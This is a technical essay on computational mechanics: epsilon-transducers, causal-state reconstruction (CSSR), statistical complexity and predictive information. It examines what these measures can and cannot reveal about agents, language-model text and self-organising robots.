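For the same reason, a small model reconstructed from logs is weak evidence that the agent is simple. The model may be small because the environment did not require complex behaviour.

Even the unrestricted agent model describes only behaviour. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) use transducers because transducers capture a system's external behaviour and not its internal state, and then ask how that behaviour might relate to pursuing a goal. The number of states doesn't answer this question. Baltieri and colleagues gave the three-mode controller no goal, but it holds the bit for longer after a reading of 1, so the bit is 1 for 56% of the time. A controller that holds after every 1 and resets after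 every 0 would keep the bit at 1 for 80% of the time, and its agent channel has only one causal state.

### The smallest predictive model

Developers may want to test an AI agent in a simulated environment, or sandbox, before releasing it. In *AI in a vat*, Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) asked how much such a simulation can leave out without the agent being able to notice. The title refers to a thought experiment in which a computer feeds a brain the signals a real world would produce. The agent can notice only differences in its interface, which they define as the probabilities of outcomes for every sequence of actions, so the simulation can use any mechanism that generates the same interface as the real environment.

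One such mechanism stores the entire history. It works for every interface, but its memory never stops growing. A designer can shrink a model by merging states that give the same outcomes and lead to equivalent states with the same probabilities. Rosas and colleagues prove that if the model is predictive, meaning that its states contain only information available from the past, this merging always ends at the epsilon-transducer. The epsilon-transducer is therefore the minimal predictive model of an interface. The same holds for a model of an agent's behaviour, with observations and actions exchanged.

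The word "predictive" matters here because a mechanism can need less memory than the best predictor of its output, as with the three-state source in the first section. One of Barnett and Crutchfield's channels runs on a mechanism with two states and 1 bit of memory, but its epsilon-transducer has infinitely many states and a C of about 2.71 bits. Rosas and colleagues also describe models that have even fewer states because they allow negative "probabilities". Nobody can simulate these models step by step or interpret their states, and their paper presents this as a general trade-off between efficiency and interpretability.

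In 2001, Michael Littman and Richard Sutton proposed nearly the same construction, called predictive state representations, in reinforcement learning, which trains agents through rewards. These representations describe a history by its predictions for a set of tests. Each prediction is the probability of certain observations if the agent takes certain actions. In practice, a designer picks a finite set of core tests. The epsilon-transducer is the ideal case, in which two histories count as the same only if they give the same predictions for every test.

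Baltieri and colleagues reverse the tests to describe agents, so that each test measures how likely a sequence of actions is given a sequence of observations. Two questions are enough to identify the mode of the reset-and-hold controller: what does it do now, and what will it do next if the reading is 1? The answers are 0 then 1 in α, 1 then 1 in β, and 1 then 0 in γ. Behavioural evaluations of AI systems use tests of the same form, though for a complicated agent nobody knows in advance which tests would be enough.

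### A ranking that depends on the type of memory

C measures a strategy's complexity in bits, but which of two strategies is more complex can depend on the kind of memory the agents use. *How Quantum Agents Can Change Which Strategies Are More Complex* (Kechrimparis, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) shows that the order of two strategies can reverse when the agents may store their memory in a quantum system, even though the observations and actions remain ordinary symbols.

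In the main example, two agents imitate particle detectors. At each step a particle either arrives or doesn't, independently of the past. Alice's detector accurately reports whether a particle arrived at the previous step, so Alice has to remember the last input. Bob's detector reports immediately, but it misses a particle with probability α, and after each detection it is blind for one step and reports nothing. Bob therefore has to remember whether his detector is ready or blind.

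Suppose particles arrive 80% of the time and Bob's detector misses half of them. Alice's memory is in one state 80% of the time and in the other 20%, so her C is 0.722 bits. Bob's detector moves from ready to blind with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and always returns to ready at the next step. It is therefore ready 1/1.4 ≈ 71% of the time, and his C is 0.863 bits. With ordinary memory, Bob's strategy is more complex than Alice's.

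Bob's two states don't always lead to different behaviour. A blind detector reports nothing, but a ready detector may also report nothing, because it missed the particle or there was none. Ordinary memory still has to keep the two states fully distinct. A quantum memory can store them as overlapping states, which are only partly distinguishable and take up less information. This reduces the memory Bob needs to about 0.516 bits. Alice's next report depends entirely on which state she is in, so her states cannot overlap. She still needs 0.722 bits, so her strategy becomes the more complex of the two.

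| Strategy | Ordinary memory (bits) | Quantum memory (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Alice (delayed report) | 0.722 | 0.722 |
| Bob (unreliable, with blind step) | 0.863 | 0.516 |

At this rate of arrivals, the reversal occurs for any α between about 0.3 and 0.68. Kechrimparis and colleagues also prove that whenever a strategy needs less quantum memory than classical memory, there are other strategies that need the same amount of either kind, and that this amount lies between the first strategy's two requirements. They expect reversals to be very common for this reason. In another of their examples, the type of memory determines which of two input streams makes a single strategy more complex.

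For AI systems that run on ordinary computers, the classical ranking still applies. But C measures the memory a strategy needs on a particular kind of machine, so comparing C is not enough to show that one strategy is inherently more complex than another. A version of E comes closer to an absolute measure. Kechrimparis and colleagues define the predictive information of a channel as the information its past gives about its future outputs when the future inputs are known. They prove that every agent, classical or quantum, needs at least this much memory to carry out the strategy, though it may need more.

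Memory can be measured in more than one way, even for one type of machine. *Dimension Reduction for Quantum Adaptive Agents* (Sundar and Elliott, 2026) distinguishes the average information a memory holds from the number of distinct states it must have room for. A memory that rarely uses most of its states holds few bits on average but still needs space for all of them. Sundar and Elliott compressed the memory of a quantum agent, which acts as a resettable clock, to four dimensions. In their search over simplified classical agents, the first to match its accuracy had eleven states.

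### Whether anyone can build one

Some researchers in agent theory regard transducers as the most promising part of computational mechanics for their subject. An epsilon-machine describes a sequence that unfolds on its own, while a transducer describes how a system would respond to different circumstances. Any account of goal-directed behaviour has to include those responses. Transducer theory is also much less developed than epsilon-machine theory, so there may be more left to find.

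The same researchers suspect that constructing exact epsilon-machines is computationally intractable for realistic systems, although they know of no proof. Transducers are even harder to construct, because they have to be correct for every sequence of inputs. With two possible observations and two possible actions, there are four possible pairs at each step and about a million possible histories of ten steps. With ten possible observations and ten possible actions, there are 10²⁰ histories of the same length.

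An agent with finite memory doesn't necessarily have a finite description. Vardhan's forum post *Realizability for Finite State Reactive Agents* examines which agents a finite transducer can describe faithfully. A machine that has finitely many internal states and updates them without hidden randomness can sort histories into only finitely many classes. With hidden randomness, the number of classes can be infinite, as the channel with the two-state mechanism shows. Even a finite number can be far too large to be useful. For a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens that reads only the last 1,000 tokens, the number of possible contexts has about 4,700 digits. Many of these contexts may lead to the same predictions, but an analyst would have to find out which.

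Barnett and Crutchfield are more optimistic about small systems. Because the state, input and output determine the next state, an analyst who has a candidate structure can estimate its probabilities about as easily as those of a Markov chain. Finding the structure is harder, and they suggest working through a list of candidates. An analyst can also save effort by merging histories whose futures are similar but not identical. The resulting model has fewer states, but it is no longer the unique minimal model of the theorems, and its size depends on how much error the analyst allows.

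A large transducer may also split into smaller ones. *From monoliths to modules* (Boyd, Nowak and colleagues, 2025) develops methods for finding such splits. In one example, an agent moves on a grid, and one transducer tracks its horizontal position while another tracks its vertical position. On a 100 by 100 grid, two models with 100 states each replace a single model with 10,000. The methods cover only networks in which past outputs cannot influence future inputs, so they don't yet extend to an agent connected to its environment, whose actions influence what it observes next.

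## How much data causal-state reconstruction needs

The values of h, C and E so far were calculated from known probabilities. Someone with a log has only counts and must infer the causal states from them, which is called causal-state reconstruction. The even process from the first section, whose 1s come only in blocks of even length, is a good test case because it is small but difficult. Its h is 0.667 bits per symbol, and its C and E are both 0.918 bits.

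Although the process has only two states, no finite window of past symbols is always enough to predict it. If the last ten symbols include a 0, counting the 1s since then gives the state. If all ten are 1s, which happens 1/32 of the time, the window doesn't show whether the current block has had an even or an odd number of 1s. The best forecast is then a 1 with probability 2/3, the same as with no knowledge of the past. Longer windows fail less often, and a window of twenty symbols fails about once in a thousand steps.

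These failures affect E more than h. An analyst who knew all the probabilities but used only ten-symbol histories would estimate h at 0.675, about 1% too high, and E at 0.81, about 12% too low. The error in E is larger because the formula for E multiplies the small error in h by the block length.

### Growing a machine from counts

Shalizi, Shalizi and Crutchfield, in *An Algorithm for Pattern Discovery in Time Series*, describe Causal-State Splitting Reconstruction (CSSR), a method that can handle the even process. It starts with a single state, which assumes that the symbols are independent, and adds states only when the counts require them. In each round, it extends every history one symbol further into the past and checks how often a 1 comes next. If that frequency differs significantly from the frequency in the history's current state, CSSR moves the history to another state that matches,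 or creates a new state if none does.

The table follows CSSR through 10,000 symbols from the even process, with histories of up to three symbols and a significance level of 0.01.

| Most recent symbols | Frequency of a 1 next | What CSSR does |
|---|---|---|
| (none) | 0.669 | starts with one state |
| 0 | 0.500 | creates a state |
| 1 | 0.752 | creates a state |
| 00 and 10 | 0.495 and 0.506 | keeps them with 0 |
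| 01 | 1.000 | creates a state |
| 11 | 0.671 | puts it in the starting state |
| 000, 100 and 110 | 0.505, 0.484 and 0.506 | keeps them with 0 |
| 001 and 101 | 1.000 | keeps them with 01 |
| 011 | 0.508 | moves it to the state of 0 |
| 111 | 0.751 | moves it to the state of 1 |

CSSR now has four states. Two of them contain only the empty history and unbroken runs of 1s, and the process never returns to them once a 0 has appeared, so CSSR deletes them. Of the remaining two, one holds the histories that end in 0, together with 011, and the other holds 01, 001 and 101.

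The last step makes the transitions deterministic. CSSR splits any state whose histories lead to different successor states on the same next symbol. Here no state needs splitting, and the result is the machine that generated the data. Its first state emits a 0 with estimated probability 0.497 and stays, or emits a 1 and moves to the second state, which always emits a 1 and moves back.

The deterministic transitions also let an observer who has seen a single 0 track the state through a block of 1s of any length, even though CSSR looked at histories of only three symbols. Variable-length Markov models, an older family of methods, would need infinitely many states for this process because they describe each state by one particular ending of the history.

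### Two settings that create or hide states

An analyst has to choose the maximum history length and the significance level. To see the effect of the first, suppose that CSSR knew the exact probabilities of the even process but stopped at one, two or three symbols. The resulting machines would have these values:

| Longest history | States | h (bits per symbol) | C (bits) | E (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
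| 1 | 2 | 0.874 | 0.918 | 0.044 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.792 | 1.459 | 0.208 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.667 | 0.918 | 0.918 |

With histories of length 1, the reconstructed machine has the right number of states and the right C, both by coincidence, but it is the wrong machine and misses nearly all of E. At length 2, it has one extra state, for histories that end in 11. So a reconstruction can be wrong even if its C is right, and a short history length can add states as well as hide them.

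Each very long history occurs only a few times, so chance differences in the counts look like real ones and CSSR creates too many states. The step that makes transitions deterministic then tends to add even more.

The significance level is the probability that CSSR separates two histories that really have the same forecast. At a level of 0.01, a thousand comparisons of such histories would produce about ten accidental splits. A stricter level prevents most of these splits but makes small differences between forecasts harder to detect. For example, at a level of 0.001, a simple test needs about 7,000 occurrences of a history to distinguish a 0.52 chance of a 1 from a 0.50 chance. With unlimited data, the choice of level would not matter.

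In *Blind Construction of Optimal Nonlinear Recursive Predictors for Discrete Sequences*, Shalizi and Shalizi ran CSSR repeatedly on data from the even process. They measured error as the distance between the true and predicted probabilities of ten-symbol sequences, on a scale from 0 to 2. With 100 symbols, CSSR found 1.6 states on average and had an error of 1.10. With 1,000 symbols it found 2.2 states on average and the error fell to 0.19. With 10,000 it found two states every time, with an error of 0.02. They also tested a standard alternative, which fits hidden Markov models (sources with unobserved internal states) of several sizes and keeps the one that does best on fresh data. At 10,000 symbols this method also chose two states, but its error was 1.15. The comparison is somewhat biased towards CSSR, because the alternative started from models in which every state could lead to every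 other, and none of them reached the right structure.

### How long a history the data can support

Reconstructing the even process requires histories of only three symbols. Other processes may require longer histories than the data can support, and a short calculation gives the maximum length.

When L is large, about 2^(hL) histories of length L account for nearly all of the probability, and each of them has a probability of about 2^(−hL). A record of N symbols contains about N windows of length L, so a typical history occurs about N × 2^(−hL) times. This number falls to one when

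L = log₂ N / h

For a million symbols from the even process, L = 19.9 / 0.667 ≈ 30. Most histories longer than that occur once or not at all, which is too rarely to estimate what usually follows them. The practical limit is lower, because one occurrence is hardly enough to estimate a frequency. For a typical history to occur 100 times, L can be at most about 20.

Text requires much more data. If each token carries 3 bits of uncertainty even when the whole past is known, a trillion tokens support histories of only log₂(10¹²) / 3 ≈ 13 tokens, or 11 if each history is to occur 100 times. Each further token of history requires eight times as much data, so histories of 100 tokens would require about 10⁹⁰ tokens.

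Marton and Shields (1994), in *Entropy and the Consistent Estimation of Joint Distributions*, proved the exact condition for a broad class of processes that includes the even process. The observed frequencies of blocks converge to their true probabilities as N grows, provided that

L ≤ log₂ N / (h + ε)

for some fixed ε greater than zero. They also showed, as Shalizi and colleagues report, that the frequencies do not converge if L is log₂ N / h or more. The figures of 30 symbols and 13 tokens therefore mark the point where estimation fails, and a usable history has to be shorter.

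The formula requires h, which an analyst usually doesn't know in advance. To be cautious, they can replace it with its largest possible value, the logarithm of the number of different symbols. A million binary symbols are then enough for histories of up to 19 symbols. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a trillion tokens are enough for histories of up to two tokens.

This limits the length of the histories an analyst can compare, but not the memory of the reconstructed machine. The even process has unlimited memory, but histories of three symbols are enough to reconstruct it because every state contains at least one short history that identifies it. Some processes have no such short histories. For example, CSSR needs histories of length p to find the states of a sequence that repeats every p symbols. If the data cannot support histories of the required length, no choice of settings will recover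 the true states.

### Sources with infinitely many causal states

Shalizi and colleagues proved that the probability that CSSR gets the states wrong goes to zero as the record grows. Their proof assumes that the process has finitely many causal states, which is often false even for simple sources. *Divergent Predictive States* (Jurgens and Crutchfield, 2021) studies sources like the three-state one in the first section, whose output can leave an observer unsure of the internal state. New sequences of symbols usually keep producing new belief states. In general there are uncountably many belief states, and C is infinite.

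An infinite C can't distinguish one such source from another, so Jurgens and Crutchfield measure how fast it diverges. They divide the space of beliefs into cells of width δ and calculate the entropy of the distribution over cells. For small δ this grows as

C(δ) ≈ d log₂(1/δ)

They call d the statistical complexity dimension. Halving the cell width requires d more bits of memory. If the process has finitely many causal states, d is 0. If a source with n internal states generates the process, d is at most n − 1, because n − 1 probabilities specify a belief about which state the source is in.

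For a source with two internal states, d equals h divided by the average rate at which new symbols shrink the differences between beliefs, as long as different symbols never lead to overlapping ranges of beliefs. In one of Jurgens and Crutchfield's examples, every symbol shrinks the differences to a third and h is 1 bit. The formula gives 1 / log₂ 3 ≈ 0.63, the dimension of the Cantor set, a fractal made by repeatedly removing the middle third of a line. But the output is a sequence of fair coin flips, so all the beliefs give the same forecast, and merging them leaves one causal state, with C = 0. Jurgens and Crutchfield describe such cases as rare and easy to check for, but the example shows that the set of beliefs about a mechanism can be complicated even when its output is not.

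The past of a source with n internal states can affect its future only through the current internal state, so E cannot exceed log₂ n bits. Even when a source with two internal states has an infinite C, its E is at most one bit.

### Drift, symbols and short samples

The proof also assumes that the same past always gives the same forecast. A system that learns or receives an update violates this assumption, and the change can look like memory. Suppose a program emits 1s with probability 0.9 for the first half of a log and 0.1 for the second half, each time independently of the past. Across the whole log, 82% of 1s are followed by another 1, but only 18% of 0s are followed by a 1. CSSR would find at least two states, although the program had no memory in either half.

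The scores also depend on the choice of symbols and, for continuous signals, on the resolution of the measurements. If a robot alternates between left and right, its log has C = 1 bit, but C is 0 if the analyst records both actions as "move".

Garrone (2025), in *Characterizing Agent-Based Model Dynamics via ε-Machines and Kolmogorov-Style Complexity*, had this problem with a simulation of people caring for elderly relatives. When he pooled the data from all pairs of carer and relative and sorted values into coarse ranges, the best model had no memory. When he analysed each pair separately and coded the walkability of its surroundings by the order of successive values, some local structure appeared. Both the pooling and the coding had changed, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. If the windows used for coding by order overlap, neighbouring codes share values, which limits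 which code can come next and makes even independent noise look structured.

Short samples affect E most severely. Suppose an analyst estimates E from 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, using blocks of 20. The record contains 981 such blocks, nearly all different, so the estimated block entropy is log₂ 981 ≈ 9.9 bits, when the true value is 20. Blocks of 19 give almost the same figure, so the estimated entropy rate h is close to 0 and the estimated E is about 9.9 bits, as they would be for a sequence that repeats with a period of nearly a thousand steps. The true values are h = 1 and E = 0.

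Correction formulas become unreliable when the number of possible blocks is similar to the number of samples. A simple check is to shuffle the log and estimate E again. Shuffling destroys any real order, so any E that remains is bias.

### Two partial remedies

CSSR returns a single machine, even if the data fit several about equally well. Strelioff and Crutchfield (2013), in *Bayesian Structural Inference for Hidden Processes*, instead give a probability to each of 36,660 candidate machines with two symbols and up to five states. The method traces the data through each machine, rules out those that could not have produced the data, and calculates the probability of the others from how many times the data used each transition. A penalty for every extra state favours small machines until the data justify larger ones.

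With 64 symbols from the even process, the correct machine received a probability of 99.41%. For the golden mean process, it received 78.7% at 64 symbols and 99.998% at 16,384. This is far less data than CSSR needed, but the list of candidate machines was certain to include the correct one, and it contained only machines that differ in which sequences they forbid. Any process in which every sequence is possible, however improbable, would count as a single state. Both test processes forbid some sequences. A log in which any action can sometimes follow any other would need a longer list, and Strelioff and Crutchfield planned to extend the method in this way.

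They also tried a source with two internal states and infinitely many causal states, which no machine on the list could match. With 16,384 symbols the estimate of h was accurate, but the most probable machine had only an 8.63% probability, and four others were nearly as probable. All five had five states, the maximum allowed. The estimates of C still showed no sign of converging at 131,072 symbols. So an accurate h in a study of AI behaviour doesn't mean the reported C is accurate.

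To deal with drift, Strelioff and Crutchfield recommend dividing the record into overlapping segments and analysing each one. If a source switches from the golden mean process to the even process, the early segments give the first machine and the late segments give the second. Analysing the whole record at once gives a more complicated machine that combines them. The method works only if the source changes slowly enough for each segment to contain sufficient data.

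Kernel epsilon-machines are intended for data with continuous values or too many causal states to list. Jurgens and Brodu (2024), in *Inferring Kernel ε-Machines*, represent each past as a point in a geometric space, where pasts with similar futures lie close together. They then reduce this space to a few coordinates, so the analyst can study the shape formed by the causal states without deciding where one state ends and the next begins.

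Jurgens and Brodu tested the method on a simulated pendulum, a simulated butane molecule, the monthly record of sunspots, and more than a decade of measurements from a crop field. None of these systems pursues a goal, so the tests don't show how well the method would work on one that does. The estimates converge as the record grows, but Jurgens and Brodu note that the rate may be difficult to determine. The analyst also has to choose how to measure similarity between sequences, and this choice determines the geometry.

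### English at long range

By the calculation above, counting the histories in a trillion tokens of text would reach back about 13 tokens, or some 60 characters. Language models can use much longer histories because they generalise from similar ones, even if the exact history wasn't in their training data. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026) gave passages of real text to four models with between 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, and recorded the probability P that each model assigned to the token that actually came next. The code length, −log₂ P, is the number of bits needed to encode that token using the model's prediction. The average code length can't be lower than the true uncertainty about the next token, and it is higher if the model predicts badly.

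In a 1951 study, Claude Shannon had people guess the next letter of a text and inferred that the uncertainty levels off after about 100 characters. Scheibner and colleagues found that on web pages and Wikipedia the code length was still falling at around 10,000 characters. Beyond 1,000 characters, the code lengths from three of the four models were almost identical, so the decline is unlikely to be a peculiarity of one model. Poetry was harder to predict, but its code length seemed to level off.

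They also measured long-range dependence without a language model, using the mutual information between pairs of characters a given distance apart. With 93 characters there are 8,649 possible pairs. The sampling error is roughly this number divided by the number of samples, which was about a billion, so they could detect very weak dependence. On web pages, the dependence extended over thousands of characters, and a tenfold increase in distance reduced it by only about a quarter. On Wikipedia it was weaker and seemed to fall off faster beyond 1,000 characters.

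These results bear on whether the predictive information E of English is finite. Let h(L) be the uncertainty about the next character when the previous L characters are known. Then

E = Σ [h(L) − h], summed over all L from 0 upwards

The sum E is finite if h(L) − h shrinks clearly faster than 1/L, and grows without limit if it shrinks like 1/L or more slowly. Wolfgang Hilberg argued in 1990 that Shannon's data fit a decline like 1/√L, which would make E infinite. Scheibner and colleagues observed a slower decline at long range than expected from the short-range data, and they couldn't rule out that h itself is zero. A longer record might still show a plateau, so whether E is finite remains an open question. In the measurements of web pages and Wikipedia, E is still growing at 10,000 characters, so any estimate from shorter windows is too low.

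E is finite for text generated by a language model with a fixed context window. The model chooses each token using a limited number of earlier tokens, so E can't be greater than the information those tokens hold. One of the four models, OLMo 2 1B, has a window of 4,096 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,278. If it wrote endlessly with a sliding window, its E would be at most 4,096 tokens × 16.6 bits per token ≈ 68,000 bits. That is much too large to measure by counting blocks.

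### Machine stories and human novels

*Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (Tanaka-Ishii, 2026) compares how machine and human authors reuse sequences of characters. Tanaka-Ishii had four OpenAI models write 100 long stories each, in 20 parts, and matched them with human texts of similar length from Project Gutenberg. She used the number of repeated blocks in each text to estimate how many different blocks of length m its author was effectively choosing from, and fitted the logarithm of that number with a curve proportional to m^β. A higher β means variety grows faster with block length, so the text reuses less of its earlier material.

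| Model | Mean story length (characters) | β, model's stories | β, matched human texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35,000 | 0.347 | 0.414 |
| GPT-4o mini | 111,000 | 0.424 | 0.406 |
| GPT-5 mini | 347,000 | 0.505 | 0.396 |
| GPT-5 | 601,000 | 0.485 | 0.371 |

The human averages stay within a narrow range, although individual books vary widely. The models' stories vary less, and their averages range from below the human figure to well above it. Tanaka-Ishii describes β as increasing steadily with model size, but it is slightly lower for GPT-5 than for GPT-5 mini. A second exponent, from a curve based on the logarithm of m, rises with each increase in model size. GPT-5 differs clearly from human authors in these data, but some models average below humans and others above, so a high or low β isn't a general sign of machine authorship.

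The exponents also don't show whether E is finite. Tanaka-Ishii used a different kind of entropy, which gives more weight to frequent blocks, and she didn't separate the steady growth due to h from the slower growth that contributes to E, because the texts are too short to do so.

Scharringhausen (2026), in *Entropy in Large Language Models*, reports a simpler difference. He estimated an entropy rate of about 0.6 bits per word for essays by 18 language models, against 0.72 for written and 1.26 for spoken American English. These figures are weak evidence. He acknowledges that his samples were too small for the context lengths he used. At the models' most random setting, some of his estimates were negative, which is impossible for an entropy rate. He attributes one of these to a sample of only 140,000 words, but another came from more than ten million. The models also wrote about a few lists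 of subjects, such as countries and varieties of apple, while the human texts covered many genres.

Even a reliable measurement of long-range structure would not be evidence of a goal. A program could pick one of two coins at random, one that lands heads 90% of the time and another that lands heads 10% of the time, and then toss that coin forever. Any two tosses would share 0.32 bits of information, however far apart they were, because each gives evidence about which coin the program picked. E would be one bit. Yet the program has no goal, and it makes no choices after picking the coin.

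The topic of a text can have the same effect as the coin. An article about volcanoes keeps using related words, and a reader who has identified the topic can predict them better. Scheibner and colleagues consider this kind of explanation for the falling code length. They note that, for texts without a plateau, knowing the topic would have to leave less than half a bit of uncertainty per character, so a broad subject label would not be enough. Other possible explanations are direct dependence between distant passages and a hierarchy like that of grammar. None of these explanations requires the author to be pursuing an outcome.

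Tanaka-Ishii's experiment supports the same conclusion. She gave all four models the same instruction, to write a long story part by part, yet the exponent β ranged from 0.347 to 0.505. When she asked for scientific articles instead, β was lower. Because β varied with both the model and the task, an analyst could not infer from its value what a model had been asked to do.

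## Learning robots scored by predictive information

Predictive information is harder to define and estimate for robot movement than for text, because a joint can take any angle within its range, while text comes in discrete characters. Martius and Olbrich faced this problem in *Quantifying Emergent Behavior of Autonomous Robots* (2015), the most direct early attempt to score machine behaviour with E. Their simulated robots had learned to move without any task, so there was no goal, such as walking fast, to judge them by. Martius and Olbrich therefore looked for a measure of how much structure the movement itself had.

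### Two robots without a task

One robot was a snake of eight segments with 14 motors at the joints. The other was a hexapod, an insect-like robot with six legs and three motors in each. Fifty times a second, a one-layer neural network turned the latest sensor readings s, mostly joint angles, into motor commands:

a = tanh(Cs + h)

A learning rule adjusted the weights C and h while the robot moved. It is a simplified version of a rule that raises the predictive information of the sensor readings, and it does not refer to speed, direction or any other outcome.

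The robots developed coordinated movement within minutes. The snake settled into crawling or rolling sideways, and a push could switch it from one to the other. The hexapod bobbed up and down after two minutes, showed the first signs of jumping after four, and jumped rhythmically with its whole body after eight. Because the measures require a stationary process, Martius and Olbrich froze the hexapod's weights at each of these times and recorded a million steps, more than five hours of simulated movement. They recorded 900,000 steps for each of the snake's two behaviours.

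The analysis used only one sensor per robot: a joint angle in the middle of the snake, and the up-down angle of the hexapod's right hind leg. If a sensor is physically coupled to the rest of the body, several of its readings, taken at regular intervals, can represent the state of the whole body.

### Why a finer measurement gives a higher score

Suppose a wheel starts at a random angle and turns at constant speed, once every 50 steps. An analyst divides the circle into 50 equal sectors and records which sector a mark on the rim is in. One reading is enough to predict all later ones, so E = log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6 bits. With 100 sectors E is 6.6 bits, and with 200 it is 7.6 bits. Each halving of the sector width adds one bit, without limit, although the wheel's motion stays the same.

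The same happens with any deterministic motion. At a finer resolution ε, a reading can take more values, so its entropy rises. The entropy rate does not rise with it, because a more exact past gives a more exact forecast. E measures the gap between the two, and it grows as

E(ε) ≈ constant − D log ε

where D is the dimension of the motion, roughly the number of independent quantities that specify its current state. The wheel has D = 1. So does an idealised walk in which all joint angles follow from one phase. Chaotic motion can have a fractional D.

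Noise stops this growth. If the wheel jitters, sectors narrower than the jitter mostly record noise that can't be predicted from past readings. The entropy of a reading and the entropy rate then rise together, and E levels off. With less noise, E levels off at narrower sectors and a higher value. For D = 1, a tenfold fall in noise raises that value by ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits).

To separate these effects, Martius and Olbrich wrote E as a sum. Let h_k be the uncertainty about the next reading when the previous k are known. The reading k steps back then removes δh_k = h_{k−1} − h_k of uncertainty, and

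E = Σ k δh_k

For the golden mean process, only the first term is above zero. For deterministic motion, only the terms with k close to D depend on the resolution. Apart from a constant, the terms with smaller k make up the state complexity, which reflects the information in the body's current state. The terms with larger k make up the memory complexity, which reflects dependence on earlier states. Martius and Olbrich call the sum of state and memory complexity the core complexity.

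At a fixed resolution, they list six changes that can raise E: more dimensions, less noise, larger amplitude, lower entropy rate, more state complexity and more memory complexity. A robot that makes the same movement with a wider swing or smoother bearings can therefore get a higher E without behaving in a more organised way.

### What the robots scored

Martius and Olbrich compared two estimators. The correlation sum counts how many pairs of recorded states lie within a distance ε of each other, so the analyst chooses the resolution. A standard nearest-neighbour method uses the distances from each state to the ones closest to it, so its resolution depends on the amount of data and the noise. The two methods ranked the hexapod's behaviours in opposite orders:

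| Learning time | Movement | Dimension D | Core complexity, correlation sum (nats) | E, nearest neighbours (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | bobbing up and down | 1.25 | 0.85 ± 0.16 | about 9 |
| 4 minutes | first signs of jumping | 3.36 | 3.91 ± 0.57 | about 5.5 |
| 8 minutes | whole-body jumping | 3.45 | 4.79 ± 1.03 | about 4 |

The noise in the movement increased as the robot learned, so the nearest-neighbour estimate levelled off at a lower value each time. An analyst who used only that method would conclude that learning had made the behaviour simpler.

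The correlation sum gives the more plausible order, but the evidence is limited. Martius and Olbrich analysed one recording per stage, and the ± figures describe the spread over a range of resolutions they chose by hand. The increase from two to four minutes is large, but the increase from four to eight is smaller than the spread of the eight-minute figure.

For the snake, the core complexity was 0.94 nats for crawling and 0.69 nats for rolling, although rolling ranked higher by the constant in the formula for E(ε). Crawling also had a dimension of about 1 at a coarse resolution and about 2.5 at a fine one. A claim that one movement is more complex than another therefore has to specify the scale.

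The hexapod's high scores did not depend on a goal. The learning rule did not reward height, although the robot might have looked as if it was trying to get off the ground. The weights were also frozen during the recordings, so the robot was no longer increasing its predictive information.

### Predictive information as a reward

The learning rule grew out of the work of Martius, Der and Ay (2013), in *Information driven self-organization of complex robotic behaviors*. They used predictive information as a drive, in a version that compares consecutive sensor readings:

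one-step predictive information = H(next reading) − H(next reading | current reading)

The first term rewards varied sensations and the second rewards predictable ones. A motionless robot scores zero because its sensations never vary, and one that thrashes at random scores low because its sensations are hard to predict. A robot scores well if it makes many different movements with predictable consequences. Martius and colleagues called this goal-free exploration, and suggested that a robot could later combine the movements it had discovered to pursue goals.

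In *Linear combination of one-step predictive information with an external reward*, Zahedi, Martius and Ay (2013) tested whether rewarding a robot for predictive information helps it learn a task. They added a small amount of predictive information to the reward for each of three tasks.

The first task was to swing up a pole on a moving cart and balance it. The reward was zero unless the pole was within five degrees of upright. They chose this task because it conflicts with the drive. A balanced pole gives nearly constant readings, like the well-controlled room. Predictive information sped up early learning, but the effect was not significant and depended on the exact weight given to it. Rewarding only the entropy of the readings, without the predictability term, worked better.

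In the second task, a hexapod learned to walk on flat ground with a controller already suited to walking. The extra reward made no noticeable difference.

In the third, a hexapod had to climb out of a walled trap and was rewarded only for distance beyond the walls. Adding predictive information as an extra reward sped up early learning. With no wall, the robot learned to get away reliably after about 250 rounds of learning instead of 500. With a 10 cm wall it needed 350 rounds instead of 1,100, and with a 20 cm wall 1,000 instead of 5,000. But the extra reward left the final performance the same or made it worse, and entropy alone helped just as much.

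The difficulty of finding the first reward explains this pattern. Until the robot escapes, small changes to its controller rarely bring any reward, so any drive that keeps its movements varied helps. Once it has learned to escape, the same drive still favours varied movement, even where another movement would take the robot further. Zahedi and colleagues concluded that they could not generally recommend adding predictive information to a reward in this way.

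They suggested trying other combinations. In *Information Theoretically Aided Reinforcement Learning for Embodied Agents* (2016), Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay multiplied the two rewards instead, so a robot earns little unless it does well on both. They trained a six-legged robot with 24 motors to walk forwards, with 30 runs for each of five weightings. When distance was the only reward, more than half of the runs made no significant progress. A weight of 25% on predictive information gave the best walking, but at 75% or 100% the robots walked poorly. Montúfar and colleagues attribute the improvement from adding predictive information to a smoother learning problem with fewer dead ends.

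Maximising predictive information doesn't guarantee behaviour that looks organised. Chen and Prokopenko (2024), in *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality*, calculated it for the Ising model, a grid of atoms whose spins point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. They treated each atom as a simple agent that senses the energy of its links and flips or stays as it is. Under one common update rule, predictive information was highest when the atoms barely influenced each other. An atom then flips almost every time its turn comes, which reverses the energy it senses, so its next reading is easy to predict even though the grid as a whole looks random.

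### Bi-predictability

A more recent proposal adds actions to the measure and uses it to define agency. Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, describe each step of an interaction by an observation S, an action A and an outcome S′, which in a robot is the next observation. Their measure, bi-predictability, is

P = I(S, A; S′) / [H(S) + H(A) + H(S′)]

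P is the information that the observation S and action A together share with the outcome S′, divided by the sum of the three entropies. The shared information cannot exceed either H(S) + H(A) or H(S′), and the smaller of these is at most half their sum. P is therefore at most 1/2 for any system that follows classical physics.

Hafez and colleagues argue that this ceiling falls when a system chooses actions. In a steady state, a short calculation gives the size of the fall. If S and S′ are successive readings of the same sensors, then H(S′) = H(S), and the shared information is at most H(S). Therefore

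P ≤ H(S) / [2H(S) + H(A)]

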